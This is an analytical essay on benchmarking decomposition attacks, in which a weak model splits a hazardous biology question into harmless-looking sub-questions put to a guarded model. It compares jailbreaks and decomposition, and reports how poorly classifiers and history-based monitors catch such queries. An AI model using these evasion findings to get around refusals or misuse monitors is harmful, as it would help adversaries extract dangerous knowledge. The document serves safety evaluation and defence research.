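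Judges' performance depends heavily on what they have to decide. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models uphold the norms of research integrity under pressure, two judge models applied a fixed decision rubric to 20,548 responses and agreed on 96.3% of them (kappa 0.942). Human annotators agreed with one another nearly as well. The judges' agreement fell to 92.4% on prompts the benchmark classes as covert, where the humans also agreed least.

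*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models that assess safety without reference answers, as the judges in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* do. The models were fairly reliable at spotting overt harm such as violence. They were unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and different judges often disagreed about the same text. A composer's assembled answer usually resembles technical advice more than a threat, so judges probably assess it badly too.

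Experts could check a sample of the assembled answers, but they are expensive and the texts need secure handling. A tester could first screen the judges with harmless secrets, such as recipes for invented drinks like Bluewick. Each judge would compare many pairs of recipes, one plain and correct, the other polished but with the wrong flower. A judge that favors style over substance would tend to pick the polished one. The judge would need the facts about the invented plants, because without them it could only compare the prose, but it should not be given the correct recipe. Passing the test would not qualify a judge to assess biology, where it may lack the facts, but the tester could rule out a judge that failed before any expert had to read a dangerous text.

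## Choosing the baseline

The baseline in BSD is the weak model's own misuse rate, so Brown and colleagues define uplift as:

uplift = M(W, T) − M(W)

Here M(W, T) is the misuse rate of an adversary who has the weak model W and questions the target model T, and M(W) is the misuse rate of W alone. The tester chooses W, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Suppose a model gives the same replies to a hobbyist and a team of flavour chemists, and each then pieces together 50 of 100 secret drink recipes. If the hobbyist would have managed 5 without it and the chemists 45, the uplift is 45 points for the hobbyist and 5 for the chemists.

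Researchers also subtract quantities other than M(W), and the resulting number can look like uplift while measuring something else.

### What a tester can subtract

The table lists eight candidates. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run.

| Baseline | Question behind the comparison |
|---|---|
| Guessing | Did the adversary learn anything? |
| The weak model alone | How much do splitting and the target's replies add together? |
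| The weak model answering its own sub-questions | How much do the target's replies add? |
| Web search | Does the target offer more than public sources do? |
| The best open-weight model | Would the adversary do as well by downloading a model? |
| A direct request to the target | How far does splitting get around the target's refusals? |
| A jailbreak with the same number of calls | Does splitting work better than other ways around the safeguards? |
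| A helpful-only version of the target | How much of the target's knowledge do the safeguards hold back? |

Direct requests and jailbreaks both use the target model. Subtracting either as a baseline compares two ways of exploiting the model, and doesn't measure what an adversary would lose if the model didn't exist. A developer needs that comparison to find out whether its refusal training works, but someone deciding whether the model makes the world more dangerous needs a baseline that doesn't use the model.

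A weak model sometimes does better and sometimes worse when it splits the problem itself. A real adversary would use whichever works, so the fair baseline is the higher of the model's scores with and without splitting. Jones and colleagues reported their single-model results this way. The main text of *Hidden in Plain Sight* tests a weak agent only on undivided tasks, so a reader can't tell whether that agent could have handled the easier pieces.

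Web search is the usual baseline in studies that measure how much a model helps human volunteers, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Brown and colleagues argue that searching the internet or prompting an open-weight model is enough to complete most tasks in older safety benchmarks. But they report no search baseline for BSD, though giving the weak model a search engine would be a simple experiment. A weak model that can't recall a fact may still recognise it on a web page. If it did, some of BSD's measured uplift would come from facts that a patient person could look up.

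The helpful-only model's score is a ceiling, so a tester would compare the attack's score with it rather than subtract it. Suppose a version of GPT-5 without refusals would score 90% on BSD (an invented figure). An adversary who starts from guessing, at 25%, could gain at most 65 points. An attack that scored 50.6% would have achieved about 39% of that possible gain. If the ceiling were 60%, the same score would be about 73% of the possible gain, and the safeguards would be preventing very little.

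### One attack against several baselines

GPT-5 shows how far the choice matters. BSD's improved decomposition attack reaches a misuse rate of 50.6% on it.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request to GPT-5 | 1.3% | 49.3 |
| Best jailbreak of GPT-5, 12 calls | 18.7% | 31.9 |
| Guessing among four options | 25% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B answering its own sub-questions | 27.6% to 33.2% | 17.4 to 23.0 |
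| Qwen3-235B alone (separate test, six sub-questions) | 73% | 0 |

The last row comes from a different experiment, in which Qwen3-235B replaced Qwen2.5-7B as the adversary's own model.

Brown and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B does no better than random on these questions, so their own formula gives an uplift of about 25 points. Yet the opening figure of their revised paper puts the gain at nearly 50%, which matches the 49-point gap to a direct request. That gap measures how badly GPT-5's refusals fail to contain its knowledge, but it overstates what an adversary gains. The direct request scores only 1.3%, while guessing at random among the four options would score about 25%, so an adversary could make up nearly half of the gap without any model.

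They attribute the smaller gains on the cybersecurity questions partly to fewer refusals, which seems to be the same mix-up. Fewer refusals raise the score of a direct request and so shrink the gap between it and the attack, but the formula doesn't include the direct request. If anything, a target that refuses less should give the weak model more information.

The self-answering baseline is the best of the five for measuring what GPT-5's replies contribute to an adversary with a small model, because it holds the splitting constant. Measured against this baseline, the contribution is around 20 points. With only 50 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 7 points, though some of that error cancels because both scores come from the same questions. The contribution is probably real, but the estimate is too imprecise to quote to the nearest point.

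The separate test allows a less favorable comparison. Qwen2.5-7B scores 50.6% with GPT-5's help, while Qwen3-235B scores 73% without help. The adversary in BSD's main experiment would therefore have done much better by downloading the larger model and skipping the attack. The main experiment is still useful because it shows that knowledge gets out of GPT-5 despite the refusals, but the 20 points describe an adversary who has only a 7-billion-parameter model.

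### Jailbreaks with the same budget

The next table compares the attacks at BSD's limit of twelve calls per question. For each target, it shows the best of the four jailbreaks and the better of the two decomposition attacks. The figures for o1-preview, an OpenAI model, come from the first version of the paper.

| Target model | Best jailbreak | Better decomposition attack | Decomposition's lead in points |
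|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.7% | 50.6% | +31.9 |
| o3 | 56.7% | 68.8% | +12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 74.0% | +3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7% | 46.0% | −0.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3% | 65.6% | −1.7 |
| o3-mini | 86.1% | 82.0% | −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 82.0% | −6.7 |
| o1-preview | 76.0% | 64.0% | −12.0 |

Decomposition does clearly better than a jailbreak on GPT-5 and o3, slightly worse on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and considerably worse on o1-preview.

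The revised paper claims the best result so far on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The table supports this for all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a jailbreak called adversarial reasoning scored 46.7% and the improved decomposition attack scored 46.0%. The difference is about a third of one question out of fifty, so the two attacks tied.

Picking the best of four jailbreaks for each target flatters jailbreaks a little, because a real adversary wouldn't know in advance which one to use. Adversarial reasoning is the natural choice for an adversary who has to settle on one, since it did best on four of the six targets in the first version of the paper. Its average over those six targets is 66.6%. The average for the improved decomposition attack is also 66.6%. So on the models of early 2025, decomposition had no overall advantage in accuracy over a single well-chosen jailbreak, and the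 case for one rests largely on GPT-5, which the revision added. (The attack may still attract less attention, which these scores don't measure.)

The multiple-choice format also put the jailbreaks at a disadvantage. Their inventors designed them to draw out free text, so Brown and colleagues had to adapt them. Three of the four disguised only the question and left the answer options unchanged. If the options for a Bluewick question name the maker's secret ingredients, a guarded model may refuse to answer however well the question is disguised. A decomposition attack can spread the options over several harmless questions or leave them out.

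The query budget was also small. PAIR had twelve calls, split into six parallel attempts of two rounds each, whereas the title of the paper that introduced it says "Twenty Queries". The simple adaptive attack used twelve suffixes written by another model, Llama-3-8B, and did not tune them to the target. A jailbreak that needs thirty calls to find a working prompt would look ineffective at twelve. An equal budget is still the right design, since otherwise the attack that made more calls would win, but results at several budgets would show whether the ranking holds. The composer's lucky guesses also help decomposition. Together these differences probably explain part of decomposition's 32-point lead on GPT-5, though it is hard to believe that they explain all of it.

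### Two ways to get a baseline too low

A benchmark builder who keeps only the questions that a weak model got wrong, and then uses the same model as the baseline, will underestimate that model, because it got some of those questions wrong by chance.

Suppose a weak model has an even chance of answering each of 100 Bluewick questions correctly. The builder runs it five times on every question and keeps those it gets wrong at least four times. About 19 questions pass by chance alone. The model's accuracy on those 19 was only 17% in the selection runs, but it would be about 50% in new runs, because the selected questions are no harder for the model than the rest. If the builder reported 17% as the baseline and then found that an adversary with a target model's help scored 50%, the builder would report an uplift of 33 points even though the target had contributed nothing.

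BSD is susceptible to this bias because Qwen2.5-7B both filters the questions and serves as the main adversary. New runs after the filtering remove the part of the bias that comes from luck. Another reason to prefer the self-answering scores of about 30% is that they come from such runs.

New runs don't remove the other part, because BSD's fifty questions are still the ones Qwen2.5-7B is worst at. A different small model of the same general ability might do better on them. The fifty are also a small fraction of the 1,227 dangerous questions that reached the difficulty filter. If the target model adds 20 points on those fifty and nothing on the rest, the average uplift over all 1,227 is less than one point. The true average is presumably higher, since the weak models didn't fully master every question the filter removed. But BSD measures uplift on the hardest questions its builders could find,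 and anyone who reads the result as the uplift on dangerous biology in general will greatly overestimate the general figure. Using a baseline model that played no part in the filtering would mean the questions weren't selected for that model's weaknesses, but they would still be unrepresentative of the full 1,227.

For Qwen3, the bias is in the opposite direction. BSD's answer key was set by agreement among three models, including Qwen3, so Qwen3 gave the "right" answer at least once to every question that was kept. If the same version of Qwen3 later served as the adversary, its unaided score of 73% is somewhat too high and its uplift of zero is somewhat too low. Qwen2.5-72B did not help set the answer key and still scored 68% unaided, so the larger point about open models doesn't depend on Qwen3.

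The other source of low baselines is refusal. M(W) should record what the adversary's own model can do, and an adversary's model isn't supposed to refuse. Brown and colleagues tested four large open-weight models as the adversary, with six sub-questions per question:

| Adversary's own model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5 Pro | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 37 | 81% | 47 |
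| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | about 26 | 83% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 | 88% | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 | 85% | 12 |

(Kimi K2's score alone follows from its misuse rate and uplift with Gemini.)

Llama-3.1-405B and Kimi score low on their own because of refusals, which an adversary could train away. Llama's measured uplift from GPT-5, the largest of any model's, may therefore overstate what an adversary would gain. If Llama scored 68% on its own after such training, as Qwen2.5-72B does, its uplift from GPT-5 would drop from 37 points to 3, and its uplift from Gemini from 47 points to 13.

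Llama also had to answer the original question when it acted as the composer, and it must have refused less often then to reach 71%. The several paragraphs of calm technical text in its prompt may have made the question look more ordinary. Some of the 37 points would then come from GPT-5's replies making Llama less likely to refuse, rather than from GPT-5's knowledge. A tester could check this by letting Llama answer its own sub-questions before it composes the final answer. If it scored about 60% without GPT-5, most of the apparent uplift would disappear.

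These problems don't affect a comparison between two targets questioned by the same adversary, because the baseline is the same for both and cancels out. In the table, the misuse rate is 7 to 12 points higher with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with GPT-5 for all four adversaries, whatever each adversary scores alone. A developer who only wants to know whether a new model leaks more than the last one can therefore skip the baseline. The size of the gap still depends on the adversary. It is 31 points with Qwen2.5-7B and the improved attack, because Qwen2.5-7B has little hazardous knowledge of its own and depends almost entirely on the target's replies.

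### When open models catch up

Three of the four large models in the table still gained from GPT-5, and all four gained from Gemini. Brown and colleagues add that they spent less time tuning the attack for these models, so a better attack might gain more. Qwen3's measured gain of zero from GPT-5 also has an uncertainty of 6 points. But Qwen3 scores 73% on its own, so any target can add at most 27 points, and that maximum will shrink as open models improve.

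Brown and colleagues defend their choice of a much weaker adversary partly by arguing that open-weight models have historically trailed proprietary ones by at least six months. More recent estimates of the general lag are shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best proprietary ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the gap has not been closing steadily.

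Open-weight models can catch up with an older target. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores 150.0 on the index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the two are about equal, and an adversary who can run Kimi K2.6 has little reason to question GPT-5. GPT-5's uplift for that adversary may have fallen close to zero even if GPT-5 and its safeguards haven't changed. Readers therefore need a date and the name of the adversary's model to interpret an uplift figure.

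A general index may not describe the lag in a particular dangerous field. An October 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The general figure may also be too small. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks, compared with private ones, understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. None of these estimates covers hazardous biology, where a tester would have to run the open models on the benchmark itself.

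Brown and colleagues reply that a target model can still provide uplift when the adversary has an equally capable model, even a copy of the target. They give three ways this could happen.

One is speed. In their example, an adversary runs a model on a single ordinary processor at about one token per second, while the developer's hardware runs the same model at 100 tokens per second. A 2,000-token answer then takes 33 minutes on the adversary's processor and 20 seconds through the developer's service. That difference could decide whether the adversary finishes work that requires the model to plan, try something and start again. The example is extreme, since an adversary who can pay for the service can usually rent faster hardware too.

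The developer may also have connected its model to tools that the adversary can't copy, such as search over private data, other software, or a long memory.

An open model and a guarded model may have complementary skills. The open model might know every edible plant but lose track of a plan after ten steps, while the guarded model knows fewer plants but reasons reliably. Together they might recover the Bluewick recipe when neither could alone, even if the guarded model were weaker overall. The open-weight results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Qwen2.5-72B scores 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5, but the gain could also occur if GPT-5 is simply the better model and knows some answers that Qwen doesn't.

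All three replies are sound arguments, but BSD could detect only the gain described in the last. It counts right answers within a fixed number of calls and sets no deadline, so an adversary that got the same answers a hundred times faster with the target's help would show no uplift. Its multiple-choice questions also give the target no reason to use private data or software. To measure those gains, a tester would have to set longer tasks and give the adversary the same time limit with and without the target.

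### A baseline that keeps rising

Companies that develop AI face the same choice when they assess *marginal risk*, the danger a new model adds to a baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines they could use, including human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year, and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines by whether they include modern AI. A *pre-AI* baseline allows only older technology, such as what existed in 2023, and a *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use. In BSD, GPT-5's uplift is about 25 points over guessing, which is close to a pre-AI baseline, and zero over Qwen3-235B, which is a post-AI baseline.

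A post-AI baseline can hide growing risk because it rises as open models improve. Suppose the best open model can work out 20 of 100 secret recipes this year, 40 next year and 60 the year after, and each year's new guarded model adds 10. The measured uplift is a modest 10 points every year, but the number of recipes an adversary can obtain rises from 30 to 70. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk grows without anyone detecting it.

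A fixed baseline is also flawed, because it would count knowledge that anyone could already download as uplift from the third year's guarded model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model which only reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, and says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. Publishing both M(W, T) and M(W) would show readers the total as well as the increment, whereas an uplift of 10 points, reported alone, could mean a rise from 20 to 30 or from 60 to 70.

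GovAI reports that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. If a tester uses the best open-weight model as the baseline, a company may therefore be able to cite the results as a reason to relax the safeguards being tested. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects most strongly to developers comparing a new open-weight release with their own previous one. Each release then raises the baseline for the next, so every new model looks like a small step.

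## Measuring whether the questions pass unnoticed

BSD's misuse rates come from attacks that no monitor tried to stop. Suppose a rival needs three answers to work out the Bluewick recipe, and the company that runs the model closes the rival's account after the second question. The rival has failed, but a benchmark that lets every question through would record a success. Covertness therefore needs its own measurement, and there are three things to test:

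- whether each question looks harmless when someone reads it alone
- whether a user's history reveals the aim, even if no single question does
- whether it does so before the adversary has the last answer it needs

Glukhov and colleagues' count of filter flags covers only single questions and replies.

### Single questions

Brown and colleagues tested single questions with Meta's Llama Guard 3, a classifier that gives each prompt a suspicion score. Its operator flags every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones. The ROC curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged, for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an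 AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would give 1.

They ran the classifier as Meta supplies it, and again after training it on a fifth of the prompts. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts it would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. The estimate assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Classifier | Prompts | AUC | Estimated share caught at 1% false alarms |
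|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | Sub-questions | 0.60 | 2% |
| Off the shelf | Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 6% |
| After training | Sub-questions | 0.76 | 9% |
| After training | Jailbreaks | 0.89 | 28% |

Sub-questions are harder to spot than jailbreaks both before and after training. The trained classifier would probably miss about nine sub-questions in ten at a 1% false-alarm rate, even though the training conditions favoured the defender. The same small model wrote the attacks in the training and test prompts, whereas a real company wouldn't have examples from the adversary it is trying to catch.

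Brown and colleagues also compared the prompts by the internal activity they produce in a small open model, Llama 3 8B. Jailbreaks clustered with the questions that guarded models refuse, while sub-questions mostly clustered with questions that models answer. Splitting a task into more parts made the parts look more benign. More parts also raise the adversary's accuracy, so when each question is tested on its own, asking more of them appears to have no downside for the adversary. A monitor that keeps a history might recognise a longer series more easily.

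### What the labels measure

To calculate an AUC, someone has to label each prompt as harmful or harmless. Brown and colleagues label a prompt unsafe if it derives from a BSD question and safe if it derives from a WMDP question, because guarded models refuse BSD questions and answer WMDP questions. A detector could therefore do well by learning which question set a prompt came from, without learning anything about the prompt's purpose.

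The classifier may be relying partly on wording and topic. People wrote the WMDP questions, while GPT-4.1 wrote BSD's, and some of its wording probably survives in the sub-questions. Nearly half of BSD's questions came from a round that deliberately covered new topics, so some topics may occur almost entirely among the unsafe prompts. Training may have made this worse, because with only fifty original questions, sub-questions from the same original could easily end up in both the training and the test prompts. The paper doesn't mention keeping them apart. If the two sets overlapped, the classifier could recognise a test prompt by its subject, which may partly explain the rise from 0.60 to 0.76.

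Other features of the labels make detection look harder than it would be in practice. The "safe" prompts are about pathogens and other material close to weapons, whereas most real users ask about homework, recipes and spreadsheets. BSD's sub-questions would probably be easier to distinguish from that ordinary traffic. Some "unsafe" sub-questions are also innocent by any reasonable standard. If a rival and a home cook both ask what makes flower dyes fade, no classifier can tell which of them is asking from the question alone.

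BSD's pipeline tested its questions on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and discarded the 2,815 that weren't refused. GPT-4.1 wrote both the kept and the discarded questions under the same instructions. Sub-questions derived from the discarded ones would therefore make a better "safe" group than sub-questions from WMDP, since a detector could no longer rely on the difference in authorship. The tester should also keep all the sub-questions from one original question on the same side of the split.

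### A user's history

A company has to assess a user's questions together, because filtering each one separately would flag too many innocent users. If a single-question filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions, and its errors are independent, 63% of innocent users will have at least one flag after 100 questions.

Brown and colleagues built such a monitor. Their trained Llama Guard scores every question, and the system stores up to 30 of the most suspicious for each user. A classifier then reads the stored questions together and labels the user as harmful or benign. With the trained Llama Guard as this classifier, the AUC rose from 0.76 for single prompts to 0.79 for users. With the larger Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would catch about 21% of harmful users at a 1% false-alarm rate.

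The rise to 0.79 is surprisingly small. If a user sent ten harmful questions with independent scores, adding the scores would raise an AUC of 0.76 to about 0.99. Questions from one attack are not independent, and in these tests they were mixed with harmless ones, but the small classifier also seems to combine evidence poorly. The larger model saw only the questions that the trained Llama Guard chose, and this selection may account for part of its gain.

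Unrelated traffic and the use of several accounts both weaken this kind of detection.

*Magnet* argues that monitors should focus less on a user's apparent intent and instead track what the user has got the system to produce over time. For Bluewick, the monitor would keep a tally of the parts of the recipe each user has learned, however innocent each question seemed. This suits decomposition attacks well, because the attacker hides their intent but still has to collect the parts. But someone has to list the dangerous goals and their components in advance so that the monitor can recognize the parts that matter.

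### Why most flags are wrong

A detector that performs well on a benchmark can be nearly useless on real traffic, because malicious users are rare. Suppose a service has a million users, one in 10,000 of them malicious, and the detector catches 90% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. It would flag 90 malicious users and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be malicious.

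| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 |
| Innocent | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,089 flagged users, 90 are malicious, or fewer than 1 in 100. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 innocent users.

A second check on the flagged users would help. If it had the same error rates as the first monitor and its mistakes were independent, 81 malicious users and about 100 innocent ones would remain flagged. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because if one monitor flags a virologist's questions, the other probably will too.

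Researchers sometimes confuse the two kinds of error. An appendix table in Brown and colleagues' paper has a column headed "FPR", for false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a detector flags. But in every row the figure equals one minus the precision (the share of flags that are right), so the column gives the share of flags that are wrong. In the example above, the false-positive rate is 1%, but 99% of flags are wrong.

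The precision figures in that table are also hard to interpret. When the monitor with stored questions catches 90% of harmful users, its precision stays between 13% and 19% however rare the harmful questions are, which the paper presents as a strength. But the simulated histories, as the paper describes them, contain at most 400 questions. In the most extreme row, one question in 4,000 is harmful, so at least nine in ten of the "harmful" users would have sent no harmful questions. A monitor could catch 90% of such users only by flagging most of the innocent ones too. Its precision would then be close to the share of harmful users in the sample, which the paper doesn't state. Unless that row used longer histories, the precision reported there is not evidence that the monitor works.

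### Whether the warning comes in time

Brown and colleagues say that the defender succeeds by flagging a user before the user completes a harmful task, but their experiment doesn't test this. They draw between 10 and 400 questions from a user's past and test whether the monitor can tell if the user is harmful, without recording when an attack succeeded. If half of a 400-question history were harmful, the user could already have finished 16 attacks of twelve questions each. The AUC of 0.86 therefore measures how well the monitor recognises harmful users, who may already have the answers they wanted.

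To test timing, a benchmark needs to label the moment when the adversary has enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* has such a label, but for agents that carry out tasks, not for questions about hazardous knowledge. Its decomposition track uses 582 harmful and 583 benign task outlines from DecomposedHarm, a dataset that Yueh-Han Chen and others described in 2025. Each harmful outline splits a goal into three to thirteen requests and marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable. Gemma 4, an open model, wrote the agent's side of each conversation and made up the results of the agent's actions.

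The marked request is the last one in 479 of the harmful seeds, and one to six requests follow it in the other 103. A monitor that first flags one of those later requests has detected the attack too late, so DecomposedHarm's scoring counts a flag only if it comes at or before the marked request.

The 2026 benchmark also penalises early flags, because they interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong yet. Claude Opus 5 read each harmful conversation without seeing the goal or the mark, and picked the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful in itself, such as logging in with a stolen password. A flag is on time if it falls between that message and the action that carries out the goal. The median length of this window is ten messages.

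The next table shows when four monitors, all running on Gemma 4, first flagged 1,059 harmful conversations. These include the harder portion with benign requests mixed in. The researchers set each threshold on separate benign conversations, aiming for a 10% false alarm rate.

| What the monitor does | Too early | On time | Too late | Never | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
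| Reads everything, judges the overall intent | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's latest action | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Extracts suspicious quotations, judges those | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The monitors are much better at keeping decomposition attacks from passing unnoticed than at locating the harm in them, which the paper concludes they all do poorly. An adversary whom the monitor stops early has still failed, so the adversary gets through only in the "too late" and "never" columns, which total between 4.6% and 23.0%. The early flags were also mostly reasonable. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, 18 fell on preparation such as drafting a phishing message, two on steps that were already harmful, and one on something innocent.

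The percentages depend on labels that are uncertain. Opus 5 found no concretely harmful action in 70 of the 582 conversations in the main portion, whereas an earlier rating found none in 34. When GPT-5.6 Sol rated 40 conversations under the same instructions, it chose the same message as Opus 5 in 27. These disagreements mostly affect whether a flag counts as "too early" or "on time", which matters little for covertness. The end of the window matters more. An audit found that DecomposedHarm's mark comes late in roughly 17% of conversations, on a repeat of a damaging action instead of its first occurrence. A few flags that count as on time therefore probably came after the damage.

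### Easy cases and matched twins

The four monitors have AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96 on this track, far above BSD's results. Even the monitor that sees one message at a time reaches 0.90, which suggests many individual steps look harmful. An agent that logs in with stolen passwords is easier to recognise than a user who asks a biology question. The harmless conversations are also ordinary tasks, whereas BSD's "safe" prompts come from questions about hazardous subjects. The two benchmarks measure different problems, and neither benchmark's AUCs apply to decomposition attacks in general.

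*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* makes a harder comparison by pairing each of 548 harmful conversations with three "twins", which are identical to it up to a chosen point and then end with the agent refusing. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitor that judges overall intent still flagged 95% of the twins. The monitor that judges the agent's latest action flagged 47%, even though the agent had done nothing concretely harmful.

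The paper counts these flags as false positives because the agent never does the harm. That makes sense if the aim is to supervise the agent. For covertness, though, a flag on a twin is a correct detection, since the user was pursuing a harmful goal. A covertness test needs a different twin, a user who asks the same questions for an innocent reason, such as a cook who wants to make their own blue cordial. If the questions are identical, no monitor can separate the two users, and the test would show how often that happens.

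The benchmark has two further limits as a test of covertness. Each attack takes place in one conversation, but an adversary can spread questions over many, and *Magnet* found that monitoring each session separately fails in that case. The benchmark also allows a generous false-alarm rate of 10%. At 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type tested on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold, because too many benign conversations received the highest possible score. If half of the conversations are harmful and a monitor catches 94% of attacks with a 10% false-alarm rate, about nine in ten of its flags are correct. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, about one flag in 1,060 is correct.

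### Uplift at a stated false-alarm rate

BSD reports uplift and detectability as separate results. The 2026 monitoring benchmark reports detection at a fixed false-alarm rate but no uplift. A high uplift might come entirely from attacks that a monitor would have stopped, and neither benchmark would reveal it. None of the papers discussed here proposes a combined score, but the following suggestion would be simple to try:

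1. Run the monitor on the histories of innocent users, and set its threshold so that it flags a stated share of them, such as 1% a month.
2. Run the attack with the monitor switched on, and cut the adversary off at the first flag.
3. Let the composer answer from the replies that arrived before the flag.
4. Subtract the baseline as usual.

Take the earlier example of a weak model that works out 12 of 100 secret recipes alone and 47 with help. With invented figures for the monitor, the results might be:

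| Innocent users flagged per month | Recipes worked out | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 47 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 41 | 29 |
| 1% | 31 | 19 |
| 10% | 18 | 6 |

This score accounts for how early a flag comes without needing a label for the moment of success. A flag after the last useful reply leaves the uplift unchanged, and a flag halfway through still leaves the adversary with whatever it has learned by then. A company could also use the score to see how many innocent customers it would have to inconvenience to reduce uplift by a given amount.

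The innocent histories would have to include those of biologists and security researchers, since any monitor would look precise if the innocent users only asked for recipes. The simulated adversary should also be free to change its questions in response to the monitor. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* warns that good performance on its fixed conversations is not evidence of robustness against a deliberate adversary. An uplift score from a simulated adversary that ignores the monitor would not be evidence of that robustness either.

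## What a score says about real danger

With GPT-5's help, the adversary in BSD's main experiment correctly answered about 13 more multiple-choice biology questions out of 50 than it would have by guessing. That adversary was a small language model. A person who wanted to hurt someone with those answers would have to produce them without a list of options, fit them into a workable plan and carry out the plan in a laboratory. Any of these differences could make the score overstate or understate the danger.

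BSD also cannot measure some harms. Brown and colleagues open their paper with a man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT ordinary-looking questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A web search answers such questions, so a benchmark that keeps only hard questions would leave them out.

### From the right option to a workable plan

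Corrected for lucky guesses, a score of 50.6% means the adversary knew about 34% of the answers. If a plan needs five such facts, and the adversary's chance of knowing each one is independent of the others, the adversary would know all five about 0.5% of the time.

That calculation underestimates the chances of a rival who wants the Bluewick recipe, because the rival can mix a test bottle, see that the dye has faded and ask more questions. It is more accurate when an attempt takes weeks and its failure doesn't reveal which fact was wrong.

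Studies with human volunteers give some evidence about this step. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others also had several leading models of 2025. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without the models and a little over 17% with them. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. The accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.)

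The gain varied a lot between tasks. On a coding task about assembling DNA fragments, novices with models averaged 78% and those without averaged 17%. On a long virology design problem, novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models made no difference there because everyone had received the key scientific paper and only had to interpret it. If so, the models helped people find knowledge more than apply it. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for that problem, so the result is weak evidence.

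### From a plan to practical skill

The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 volunteers had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and gave the volunteers goals but no instructions. The volunteers had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

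A randomized trial assigned 76 volunteers to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was whether volunteers completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |
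| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

Five people completed the core sequence with the internet alone and four with the models, too few to support firm conclusions. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

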